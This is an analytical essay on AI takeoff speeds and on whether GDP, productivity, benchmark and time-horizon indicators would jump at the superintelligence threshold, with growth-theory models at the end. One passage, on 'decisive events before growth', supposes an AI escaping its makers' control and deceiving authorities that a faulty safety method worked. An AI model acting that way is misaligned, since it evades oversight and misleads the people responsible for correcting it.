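# Economic and capability indicators at the threshold of general superintelligence

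## The threshold, the indicators and what would count as a jump

A general superintelligence is an AI system that, together with any machines it directs, outperforms humans at every task. None exists yet. Machines overtake humans at one task after another, and the threshold is the point at which they overtake humans at the last remaining task. Economists and AI researchers track AI and its effects through indicators such as a country's output, its productivity, AI systems' test scores and the length of the tasks those systems can complete. It is an open question whether, around the threshold, these indicators would jump, start to climb faster or continue much as before.

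Forecasters would like to use the indicators as a warning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for a slow "takeoff" (the passage from weak AI to AI that transforms the world), in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. If that holds, anyone watching output will see the change coming. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, doubts that it will. He focuses on the "point of no return", the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could come years before output speeds up. Firms have to design products, build factories and displace incumbents before a new capability adds much to output, while gaining political or military influence may take far less time. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, so output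 would give no useful warning. Kokotajlo grants that output could also speed up before the point of no return, and claims only that the link between output and danger is loose.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no capability threshold brings abrupt effects to warn about, because industries take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology. Both sides expect output to lag well behind capability, but they disagree about what happens during the lag. Some economists are watching for abrupt effects anyway. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows signs proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, including the ratio of capital to output, and adds further series.

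### Where the threshold lies

Most of the literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually a weaker notion than general superintelligence and has no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists three companies' descriptions. Microsoft describes the common view of AGI as AI that can match humans at all tasks, OpenAI describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet Google's description without meeting the other two. "Outperforms humans at every task" is stricter than all three, but where the threshold falls still depends on four choices.

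One question is which humans a system has to beat. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes grading AI systems by level. The lowest grade of AI, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The next, "Competent", requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and the higher grades require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally outperforming everyone. From "Competent" upwards, the comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a machine's English prose would be compared only with that of literate, fluent writers. Taken strictly, "outperforms humans" means beating the best person at each task, which no single human could do.

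Definitions of the threshold differ on whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues leave it out, partly because robots lag behind. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence to watch for a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to mine quartz, etch chips and repair power stations. The distinction between cognitive and physical work is easy to lose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of a group of forecasters expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and describes this as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, apparently including robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which seems to describe the same survey, gives the same median year for AIs that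 are better at every *cognitive* task.

A system's economic effect also depends on its cost. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. Such a system might break every record on tests but have little effect on the economy. Economists therefore tend to work with full automation, the state in which machines can do every task needed for production more cheaply than people. In a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work around it and could do so within a year. He also distinguishes being able to perform a task from having enough computing power to replace everyone who performs it.

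Finally, an AI may be compared with one person or a whole organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a large organisation for the comparison. In the report, an artificial superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off like this, the standard would keep rising, because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it do the task.

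The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Others in the sample were asked the same about every *occupation*, and gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of almost seventy years, but suspect that the framing of the questions has a lot to do with it. These forecasts are three years old and the field has changed a good deal since, but their sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust any single date for the threshold.

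*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes, more radically, that the exact point of human parity does not matter economically, because humans and machines are good at such different things. That seems right about parity in general, but the last task still marks a definite event, however uneven the machine's abilities are, provided that one has settled the four choices above.

### Uneven skills

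AI systems' abilities are very uneven. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, notes that AI agents can handle tasks 40 to 100 times longer in software than in work that depends on reading a screen. For making coffee in the real world, it estimates that one 2025 model can handle tasks of about two minutes. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how this unevenness could affect progress. To replace a person at a job, a system needs a minimum level of every skill the job requires, and by the time its weakest skill reaches that minimum, the others may be far above it. For example, by the time cars are safe enough to drive themselves everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles.

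A machine can be far ahead of humans on most tasks for years before it passes them on the last one. The threshold depends on the machine's worst task, whereas most indicators combine many tasks. If a score records the share of a thousand tasks on which machines beat people, it rises only from 99.9% to 100% when machines pass people on the last task, a change too small to notice on a chart. An indicator moves sharply at the threshold only if the last task was holding the others back, and whether it was is a question for growth theory.

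### Four indicators

*Real GDP* (gross domestic product) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Davidson puts the world total at roughly $100 trillion, of which workers receive about half. A capability that nobody uses yet adds to GDP only through the money spent on developing it.

Growth in *total factor productivity* is the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3% and additional workers and machines account for 2 points of that, total factor productivity has grown by 1%. Economists use this growth as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation, but because it is a remainder, it also includes measurement errors.

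A *benchmark score* is an AI system's result on a fixed set of problems, usually the percentage it gets right. Scores have a ceiling, so once two systems answer everything correctly, their scores don't show which is better.

An AI agent's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, according to a fitted curve. The agent itself is usually several times faster than the person. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

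### Four patterns

The invented figures below show how an indicator might change if a machine crosses the threshold between year 4 and year 5. The top three rows give an index that had been rising by 2 points a year, and the bottom row gives a test score out of 100.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in level | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 148 | 150 | 152 | 154 |
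| Change of growth rate | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 |
| Smooth passage | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Loss of meaning | 70 | 80 | 89 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In a step in level, the index gains 42 points in one year and then returns to its old pace. This is a discontinuity in the strict sense.

A change in growth rate produces no sudden leap. In year 5 the index is only 4 points above its old path, which a cautious statistician might attribute to noise. But the change in growth rate eventually matters more than a jump. If both series continue, they meet at 166 in year 14, and the faster-growing one stays ahead from then on. Land speed records are a real example. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the record's annual increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time of the first jet-propelled cars.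 Whether the record also jumped depends on how one draws the earlier trend.

If the threshold is passed smoothly, the index will show no sign of it. AI may still have had an effect, since the gains may have come earlier, spread over all the years in which machines were taking over the other tasks.

Loss of meaning is the easiest pattern to misread. The score in the bottom row flattens because the test has no harder questions left, though the systems taking it may be improving as fast as ever. Something close to this has already happened to the time horizon, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A series can also rise beyond what its scale can measure. One METR researcher thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon.

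The indicators need not agree. In the same year, a benchmark could reach its maximum score, GDP could show no jump, and productivity could begin to depart from its trend.

### Sizing a jump in years

"Far above trend" is vague, so AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress packed into it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through an example. A quantity has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years ago it stood at 600, and now a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate; five years have really passed; the discontinuity is 95 years. In symbols, with *r* for the earlier yearly rate,

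size = (new value − last value) / *r* − years elapsed.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculation applies to its logarithm. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. A point needs at least two predecessors, since otherwise there is no trend to depart from. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed years, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden catch-up scores zero. When a series seems to have entered a faster phase, the researchers start a new trend only at the third point, so that one surprising value does not change the trend. The method requires judgement about where a trend begins and what shape it has, and AI Impacts reserves "robust" for cases in which the break with the past is clear.

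The step in the table is 42/2 − 1 = 20 years, a substantial discontinuity. The bend is 6/2 − 1 = 2 years in its first year.

Because discontinuities are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, a finding of "no discontinuity" is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the quantity was growing before. If world output grows at 3% a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require eleven years of growth in one, a rise of about 38%. If growth instead jumped overnight from 3% to 30%, the first year would bring just under nine years of ordinary progress. That is a discontinuity of about eight years, below the cut-off for a "substantial discontinuity". Faster-growing quantities need a larger jump. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year discontinuity means a factor of roughly 145,000 beyond the trend, enough to raise a one-hour horizon to more than seventy years of full-time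 work.

AI Impacts' own example is computer chess. It found a discontinuity in 2007, worth a little over five years of earlier progress, on a Swedish list that rates chess programs by having them play each other. Its later case study of the same list, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts what looks like the same jump in 2008 and measures it at four years. Part of the jump came from the testers moving some programs to faster computers at about the time a stronger program arrived. Both figures are below the ten-year mark. The jump also came after the best machine rating passed the best human one, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates to 2006.

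AI Impacts excludes the jump that occurs when a quantity first rises from zero. For example, the number of Xootr scooters (a particular make) in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Since the number had never grown before, that single scooter represents infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. Every quantity that starts at zero does this once, so such cases can't be used to estimate how often established trends break. The number of general superintelligences will go from zero to one in the same way, whatever else happens. AI Impacts argues that if a new quantity of this sort mattered much, some broader and older quantity, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump along with it. A fair test for a jump at the threshold therefore needs a series with a history before the threshold.

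## Arguments for and against a jump in value at human level

Large jumps are rare in technology. When AI Impacts reviewed the case for a jump near AGI, it had confirmed only about five discontinuities worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. Anyone who expects another at the threshold has to explain why AI should differ from most inventions. In several of the proposed explanations, AI systems improve smoothly in technical terms, but their value, meaning what they earn or what they let their owners do, could still jump.

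### Payoff thresholds

The value of AI could jump at human level even if its capabilities improve smoothly. A system that does 95% of a job and then needs a person to step in may save its owner very little, while one that finishes the job saves a salary. Similarly, suppose a boat's range grows by a few kilometres a year and the nearest island is 100 kilometres away. A boat with a range of 97 kilometres can't reach the island, but next year's model, with a range of 101, makes trade possible.

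AI Impacts replies that large rewards attract effort. Its example is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, with speed otherwise mattering little. If today's guns reached only 100 metres per second, gunmakers wouldn't wait for ordinary progress to get them to 500. They would spend more and more on reaching it, up to the point where the fast gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The first fast gun would then be much better than the old ones but also much more expensive, so its buyers would gain little even though bullet speed had jumped. If this is right, measures of value should be smoother than technical measures, the opposite of what the boat example suggests.

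Suppose the first fast gun is worth 100 old guns and costs as much as 95 of them, so the buyer gets about 5% more for the money. If the fast gun's cost then halves every two years, after two years the buyer gets 2.1 times as much for the money as with old guns, and after four years 4.2 times as much. Value for money starts to grow faster when the fast gun arrives, but it doesn't jump.

The reply holds only if gunmakers know where the threshold is, extra money gets them there sooner, and they can charge for what they deliver. If nobody knows which capability will be valuable, nobody spends ahead of time to reach it, and the gain comes as a windfall. The reply also concerns only value for money, and some gains are of other kinds. AI Impacts cites nuclear weapons as support, because they were a leap in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar. Destruction per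 dollar matters to a ministry choosing between weapons, but much less to the country under attack, so the reply is a stronger argument against a jump in economic indicators than against a sudden shift in the balance of power. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well history supports it.

### Competing with humans

Even if jumps in value were common, there would need to be a reason to expect one at human level in particular. The obvious one is that people do nearly all the world's work. An employer who can hire a person may gain almost nothing from a machine that is slightly worse at the job, but a whole wage from one that is slightly better. Few technologies overtake something as widespread and important as human labour, so this could make AI unusual.

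AI Impacts gives two arguments against a jump in value at human level. First, people differ greatly in skill, so there is no single human level for a machine to pass. A translation program that improves steadily overtakes the weakest translators first and the best ones last. Second, the program will be better than any particular translator at some tasks and worse at others, so an employer can divide the work between them. The switch would be sharp only if the employer had to choose either the person or the machine for everything.

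The first answer is more reassuring if machines improve slowly. If they need thirty years to get from the level of the weakest professional to that of the best, the change will look smooth in any statistics, but if they need six months, annual figures will show something very like a step, even though no individual was overtaken suddenly. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some important dimension, but the size of the jump depends on the width of that range relative to the pace of the machines, which can change. It also depends on price, since a program that is worse than the average translator but costs a hundredth as much may take most of the work long before it is better than anyone.

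The case against a jump is stronger for general superintelligence in the strict sense. By the time a machine beats the best person at the last remaining task, it will have passed the average person at almost everything else, so economic figures will already include any value that came from passing average people.

### Uneven skills

If self-driving cars are already far better than people at noticing bicycles when they come into use, bicycle safety could jump. Similarly, the first system able to replace people in general could cause jumps in any area where it was far more skilled than people.

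One objection from AI Impacts is that this mechanism should produce a large discontinuity whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, so the mechanism can't often produce them. The objection depends on how well the search for discontinuities was done, and AI Impacts concedes that it could have missed such cases because they resemble a new product going from zero to one or involve things that are hard to measure.

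The other objection is that replacement seldom happens all at once. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so the arrival of self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation. People use machines for what the machines do well and do the rest themselves. But some skills can't be combined this way. If a computer reacts very quickly but cannot drive safely, a human driver has no way to use its speed. Consider a job of ten steps that each take a person an hour. If machines do nine of them in a second each, the job takes just over an hour. If machines also do the tenth step in a second, the job takes ten seconds, which is about 360 times faster. Whether such an effect would spread from single jobs to the whole economy depends on "weak links", tasks that production cannot do without, which are a topic in growth theory.

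### Copying a finished system

Running another copy of an advanced AI system takes very little effort compared with training it, so once one AGI exists there could soon be millions, and the world's total intelligence would seem to jump. A variant of the argument is that developers need far more computing power to search for a good design and train it than to run the result, so when they succeed they will already own enough hardware to run a vast number of copies.

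AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused, because copying can enlarge an existing discontinuity but cannot create one. Nearly every product, and software most of all, costs a lot to design and little to reproduce, yet the world doesn't change abruptly with every release. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse audio player.

The reply holds if the previous system was only "slightly worse" at the same work and was already running in large numbers. AI Impacts grants that if human-level software appeared suddenly, it would spread fast and cause a discontinuity, but points out that its appearance would itself have been a discontinuity. The reply also depends on developers releasing their systems as they improve. If a developer kept several generations to itself and then released the latest, its customers would go from the old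 version to a much better one in a day, even without a leap in the technology.

### Whether weaker systems come first

These replies all assume a period in which people use systems that are not quite good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its makers learn to control it, doubts that this period will change much. Paul Christiano expects it to transform the economy. The two argued about it at length in 2021, after Yudkowsky responded point by point to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Neither was certain, and Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

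Christiano argues that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. If the later system could double world output in a year, the earlier one might raise it by half. If a project could take over the world for a given sum, a rival could have spent half as much six months earlier, transformed the world less completely and still made a fortune. Investors want such profits, so he concludes that someone will fund the earlier project.

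Yudkowsky accepts that every technology has precursors but denies that their effects are proportionate. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not versions of it that flew at a fifth of the speed. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the planet. He infers that some core of general ability, once its last part is in place, carries over to an enormous range of problems. The human brain evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, but it can also design nuclear reactors.

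Another of his examples is a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splittings each one causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reactor with a factor of 0.999 has less than a hundredth of one percent of its original activity, while one with a factor of 1.001 has about 22,000 times its original activity, though the factors differ by only 0.2%. The arithmetic is sound, but the example depends on feedback, so it applies to AI only if AI speeds up its own development in a similar way, which is a question for the forecasts of faster growth.

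Christiano doesn't think we can learn much from the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select for the ability to build reactors, so it is no surprise that this ability appeared abruptly. AI developers, however, are trying to make useful systems. If generality is useful, they will give up speed or low cost to get it as early as they can, so the first general systems will be weak. AI Impacts raises the same objection and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual brainpower than to language, which lets a group keep and share its inventions.

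Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that the first general systems will be weak, but he denies that much stronger ones would then be several years away, since a developer who sees an exciting result can put a hundred times as much computing power into it. He also insists that it doesn't matter that evolution never selected for building reactors, because the human case shows that a modest change to a brain can add a huge range of abilities. He seems right that such a jump is possible. But this is a single example from a process that wasn't rewarding the ability in question, so it is weak evidence about how often developers would see a jump when they test and sell their systems at every stage.

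Much of the disagreement is about whether investors know where to look. Yudkowsky argues that big advances often come from thinly funded areas, because few people knew what was there to find. The first atomic pile was a tiny part of all military research, and the Wright Flyer a tiny part of all spending on transport. Christiano agrees that thinly funded fields jump. He attributes the leap in computer Go around 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players, to a large company taking over from lone programmers, and thinks the leap was worth only a few years of progress. But he expects that by the time AI matters to the whole economy, every promising idea will have so much funding that no one can get far ahead. The gun example rests on the same assumption. The assumption becomes more plausible for the main line of AI research as the field gets more crowded, but a discovery could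 still come from outside it.

The two also disagree about the economy. Yudkowsky expects weak AI to have little effect on output even where it works well, because he thinks regulation is the main constraint on most industries. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and the rest of the time goes to getting permission to sell it. He therefore expects world output to stay near its trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules ends the world. Christiano answers that the economy has plenty of room to grow by building factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and that some countries will allow it.

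### The doubling test

Christiano makes the disagreement testable by predicting that world output will complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

The historical record favours the slow pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) identifies two times when world output doubled over some period without ever having doubled before in a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never previously doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, so a fast takeoff, in this sense, would be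 the first in about five thousand years. However, the estimates for prehistory are very rough, and growth has changed pace too few times for the record to rule much out.

The word "slow" is misleading for what the test measures. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI output triples every year and AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. The table shows such an economy, with human output growing 3% a year and reaching 100 in the year AI output catches up.

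| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | |
| 2 | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 6% |
| 3 | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 11% |
| 4 | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 24% |
| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | 53% |
| 6 | 103.0 | 300.0 | 403.0 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years to year 5 and doubles again in the following year, so Christiano's prediction is correct. But someone looking at the figures in year 2, four years before the economy became more than four times as large, would have seen a growth rate that a fast-growing country might reach without AI.

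Annual tripling of AI output is close to the dividing line. If AI output multiplies by *g* each year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2) of human output. With *g* = 3, this happens when AI output equals human output, and the total has by then just about doubled. With *g* = 10, it happens when AI output is an eighth of human output, so the total has risen by only an eighth and there has been no four-year doubling. The technology grows smoothly in both cases, so the test depends on the rate of AI growth and doesn't distinguish a jump in capability from a fast exponential. It also depends on GDP recording what AI produces, which is a problem for national accounting.

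### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that could be settled sooner, which was hard because Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions would come true only at the end of the world. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

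Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025, the last year possible, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. In July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the human contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Google had a similar result. Both companies' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved the hardest problem, so Christiano's other forecast held.

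Both men thought an AI gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%. An observer who had trusted them equally should now consider Yudkowsky's view twice as likely as Christiano's. This gives Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit (log₂(16/8) = 1). Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84)). A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* objected that the one-bit update was too large because neither man had studied the question for long, and that the fair adjustment was nearer 5%. Christiano largely agreed.

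The result's implications for sudden change are even less clear. Christiano wrote beforehand that losing might move his estimate of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on concentrated engineering effort than on steady growth in model size. But he also listed limits on what the bet could test. Theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, so a surprise would be little evidence about whether trends hold. The field had attracted little money, so it could not show whether crowded fields progress smoothly, and it mattered little to the economy. The contest was also a noisy measure, since in some years the problems happen to suit machines.

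Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The same models might have won a different medal on another year's problems. So the bet shows that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would be good at mathematics. It is weak evidence that AI got there by a jump, and it has no bearing on whether the economic value of AI will jump.

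### Decisive events before growth

Kokotajlo doubts that output is the right thing to forecast, so he sides with neither forecast. He argues that the point of no return could come before output rises sharply, and lists many ways power might change hands with little effort. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be worth the price as a political faction's secret adviser. Rival superpowers could keep their best systems off the market, where they would otherwise add to growth. AI-driven persuasion could damage public reasoning until societies can no longer deal with the danger. An AI that escaped its makers' control might only need to persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked, when many respected people already believed it had.

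He doesn't claim that any of these is likely. Growth and the point of no return both follow from advances in AI, each after its own delay, and he thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects them to arrive together. This is a fair argument for a loose connection, but it gives weaker support for a claim about which comes first, because he doesn't list the ways growth could lead as carefully as the ways it could lag. That claim is also hard to check, since the point of no return is nearly impossible to date, even afterwards.

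Kokotajlo's essay uses European colonialism as its historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not take off until around 1850. An economist looking at world output in 1700 would have seen little sign that the contest for global power was mostly over.

One commenter replied that growth in some places was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, while the world's grew by about 0.09% and then 0.18%. Kokotajlo answered that on his own series for world output, an observer would not have suspected a faster era until 1700, which was too late to matter, but he accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. The commenter's figures for Spain suggest that Kokotajlo conceded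 a little too much. Spain conquered Mexico in two years, but its population grew by only 0.13% a year in the two centuries after 1500, compared with 0.11% before. Conquest and growth had little to do with each other in Spain's case, though population is only a stand-in for output.

Other readers offered support. One cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who hold that a major new technology can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around it. Another suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, since investors look ahead, and Kokotajlo agreed that these would be a much better guide than world output, though still not a good one. Christiano remained unconvinced. He argued in conversation that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies will be able to deploy each generation and speed up the economy before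 a substantially better one exists. The disagreement is about how the time needed to put a system to work compares with the time until its successor arrives. If AI shortens the wait for a successor as much as it shortens deployment, output will still lag behind.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a long lag, but they see it as a reason to doubt that capability will govern events at all. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a time of much stronger systems. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations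 will change more slowly and so set the pace for society.

The "missing quadrant" comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies, who speak of a century's progress in a few years, take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The three researchers place themselves in the missing quadrant, among those who take both seriously, a group they consider too small.

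Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose AI made drug discovery almost instant. New drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety, so the number of approved treatments would barely rise at first. They also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. If the rules changed years after the capability arrived, approvals might rise sharply then, and the date of the jump would reflect the rule change rather than any threshold in AI.

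They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the leading AI agents' papers. They intend to repeat the tests with newer models. If the gap lasts, a system could look superhuman on most benchmarks and still be unable to do a large share of the economy's work.

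The institutional view is persuasive for the period before the threshold, and even Yudkowsky's vaccine example makes the same point about permission. The view is weaker at the threshold itself, because some of the delay in today's institutions comes from the limits of the people in them: officials have too many files to read, managers dislike reorganising, and staff need retraining. A general superintelligence could by definition do all of that work better, and new firms built around it would have no old habits to unlearn. Other delays would remain, because a law stays in force until someone repeals it, voters may refuse to hand over a decision, and a trial of a drug for a slow disease has to wait for the disease to progress. How far those delays would limit total output depends on how much of the rest of the economy can proceed despite them.

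## Growth theory: output as the last human tasks are automated

Output can grow faster than a slow-growing task only if the economy can use less of that task per unit of output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so. If the price of one task rises by 1% relative to another, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, as rice can for wheat. When σ is below 1, a limited supply of any one task keeps total output finite, even if the supply of all the others is infinite.

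*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) studies AI by combining a model of automation with Baumol's cost disease. Farming and manufacturing raise their productivity quickly, yet their share of GDP tends to shrink, while services that are hard to speed up take a growing share. Growth then depends more on essential work that is hard to improve than on the work an economy already does well.

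### The task model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into a model that they fit to American data. Total output *Y* comes from many tasks, such as tilling soil or planting seed, and *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done:

*Y* = [Σ αᵢ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights αᵢ reflect how important each task is. The formula is easier to read at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

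1/*Y* = Σ αᵢ/*Yᵢ*.

Each task adds a term αᵢ/*Yᵢ* to a sum, and the smaller the sum, the larger the output. As *Yᵢ* grows without limit for one task, that task's term falls to zero, but the other terms stay the same and still limit output.

Either people or machines can do a task. If one unit of capital produces *a* units of task *i* and one worker produces *b*, then the task's output is *Yᵢ* = *aKᵢ* + *bLᵢ*, where *Kᵢ* and *Lᵢ* are the capital and labour used. Machines and people can therefore replace each other completely within a task, even though one task can't easily replace another. Firms use whichever is cheaper per unit. A machine that costs $20 an hour and completes 10 units will replace a worker who earns $30 an hour and completes 12, because each unit then costs $2 instead of $2.50.

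In competitive markets, the share of total spending that goes to a task is αᵢ(*Yᵢ*/*Y*)^((σ−1)/σ). At σ = 0.5 this is αᵢ*Y*/*Yᵢ*, so if a task becomes ten times more plentiful while total output barely changes, its cost share falls to about a tenth, as in Baumol's cost disease. Cost shares also make the model usable, because statistics offices record spending but nobody can observe αᵢ.

### Infinitely productive machines

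Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks that takes up a share *s* of all spending, and nothing else changes. At σ = 0.5, each task's share of the total delay equals its cost share. The automated tasks no longer cause any delay, so only 1 − *s* of the total remains, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The same steps for any σ below 1 give

gain = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

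Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also assume that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP. By their figures, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by only 18% at σ = 0.3 (the formula gives nearly 19%).

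The gains become large only when *s* is close to 1. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Cost share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19 |

At σ = 0.5, raising automation from 99% to 99.9% affects less than a hundredth of the original spending but multiplies output by ten. At 100% the formula gives infinite output, which only means that the assumption of infinite productivity is no longer useful.

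### How far machines exceed people

Suppose instead that machines multiply the output of each automated task by a finite number, *m*. At σ = 0.5, those tasks still cause a delay of *s*/*m*, so

gain = 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*).

Computer engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

| Cost share of the automated tasks | *m* = 10 | *m* = 1,000 |
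|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

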